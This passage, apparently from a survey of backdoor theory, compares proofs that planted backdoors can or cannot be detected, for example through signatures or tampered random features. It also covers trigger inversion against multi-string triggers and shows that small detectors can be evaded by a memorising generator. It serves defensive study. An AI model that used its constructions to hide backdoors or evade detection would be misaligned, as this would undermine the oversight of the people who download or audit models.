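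One experiment used trigger inversion to try to fill this gap. The backdoor activated only when all of its trigger strings appeared together. The defender used an existing inversion method to propose inputs, then labelled them by running the backdoored model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as knowing the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. Finding triggered inputs became the bottleneck, as the theorem suggests it would.

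AdvBDGen's design fits Kaneko's argument, since its attacker uses a discriminator to check that a victim model could learn the triggers.

### Which attacker each proof covers

The table compares the assumptions. "Efficient" means that the defender has to finish in polynomial time.

| Result | How the backdoor enters the model | What the defender has | What the proof shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, VC bound | The attacker picks any function in a class, for a random trigger | The function, a suspect input and unlimited time | The defender wins if VC · ε is small |
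| Christiano and colleagues, circuits | As above, with obfuscation | The function and a suspect input; efficient | The defender can only guess |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The attacker adds a check to any model | Queries; efficient | The defender cannot detect it |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | The attacker tampers with random numbers | Weights and training data; efficient | The defender cannot detect it |
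| Choudhary and colleagues | The attacker edits a trained classifier | Weights; efficient | The defender cannot tell it from a noisy clean copy |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The attacker tampers with the first layer's random numbers | Weights and unlimited time | The defender does only slightly better than guessing |
| Kaneko | The attacker sets the labels of poisoned data | Weights and labelled triggered inputs; efficient | The defender can reconstruct the trigger rule |

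A dishonest supplier who builds the weights can use any of the constructions that favour the attacker, but someone who only poisons data cannot use them, because the victim chooses the random numbers and runs the training. The proofs of undetectability therefore matter most to people who download finished models or pay others to train them.

Kaneko's theorem covers only some poisoning attacks. It requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will later operate, with the labels carrying all the information about the trigger. It excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key. It also does not directly cover clean-label attacks such as COMBAT, which work through the images rather than the labels. These results give neither attackers nor defenders a guarantee for those attacks.

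Khilar interprets recovering triggers from fine-tuned weights as a practical example of Kaneko's claim. The attacker who suppressed Khilar's statistic with no trade-off had added a penalty to the training objective, which an attacker who only supplies data could not do.

### Detectors that are too small

The theorem in *Game of Trojans* assumes a detector that can represent any function. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets* that a discriminator with limited capacity can fail to separate two distributions even when they are very far apart. They studied GANs, where such a discriminator can fail to distinguish a generator that has memorised a limited set of images from one that has learned the full variety of real images.

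A simplified version shows why. Suppose a detector has 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each, so it has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and gives each image a score between 0 and 1. For any one setting, the chance that the average score on m randomly chosen real images differs from the average over all real images by more than 0.05 is at most 2 · e^(−0.005m). With 4.5 million images, the sum of these chances over all 2³²⁰⁰⁰ settings is still negligible. A generator that only reproduced those images would therefore pass every version of the detector, although it could never produce most real images.

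Doubling the number of parameters doubles the logarithm of the number of settings, so the collection has to be about twice as large. An attacker with enough capacity can therefore, in principle, evade a detector of fixed size. This gives some support to the argument by Sahabandu and colleagues that small detectors will fail, but it shows only that they can fail. The linear detector from the TrojAI tests was also small, and it often succeeded.

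A defender can also avoid this limit by changing what the detector measures. The detector in the example scores one image at a time. A program with hardly any parameters could instead look for repeats across many images. It would have a 50% chance of finding one after about 2,500 images from the memorising generator, and would almost never find one among real images if these were varied enough.
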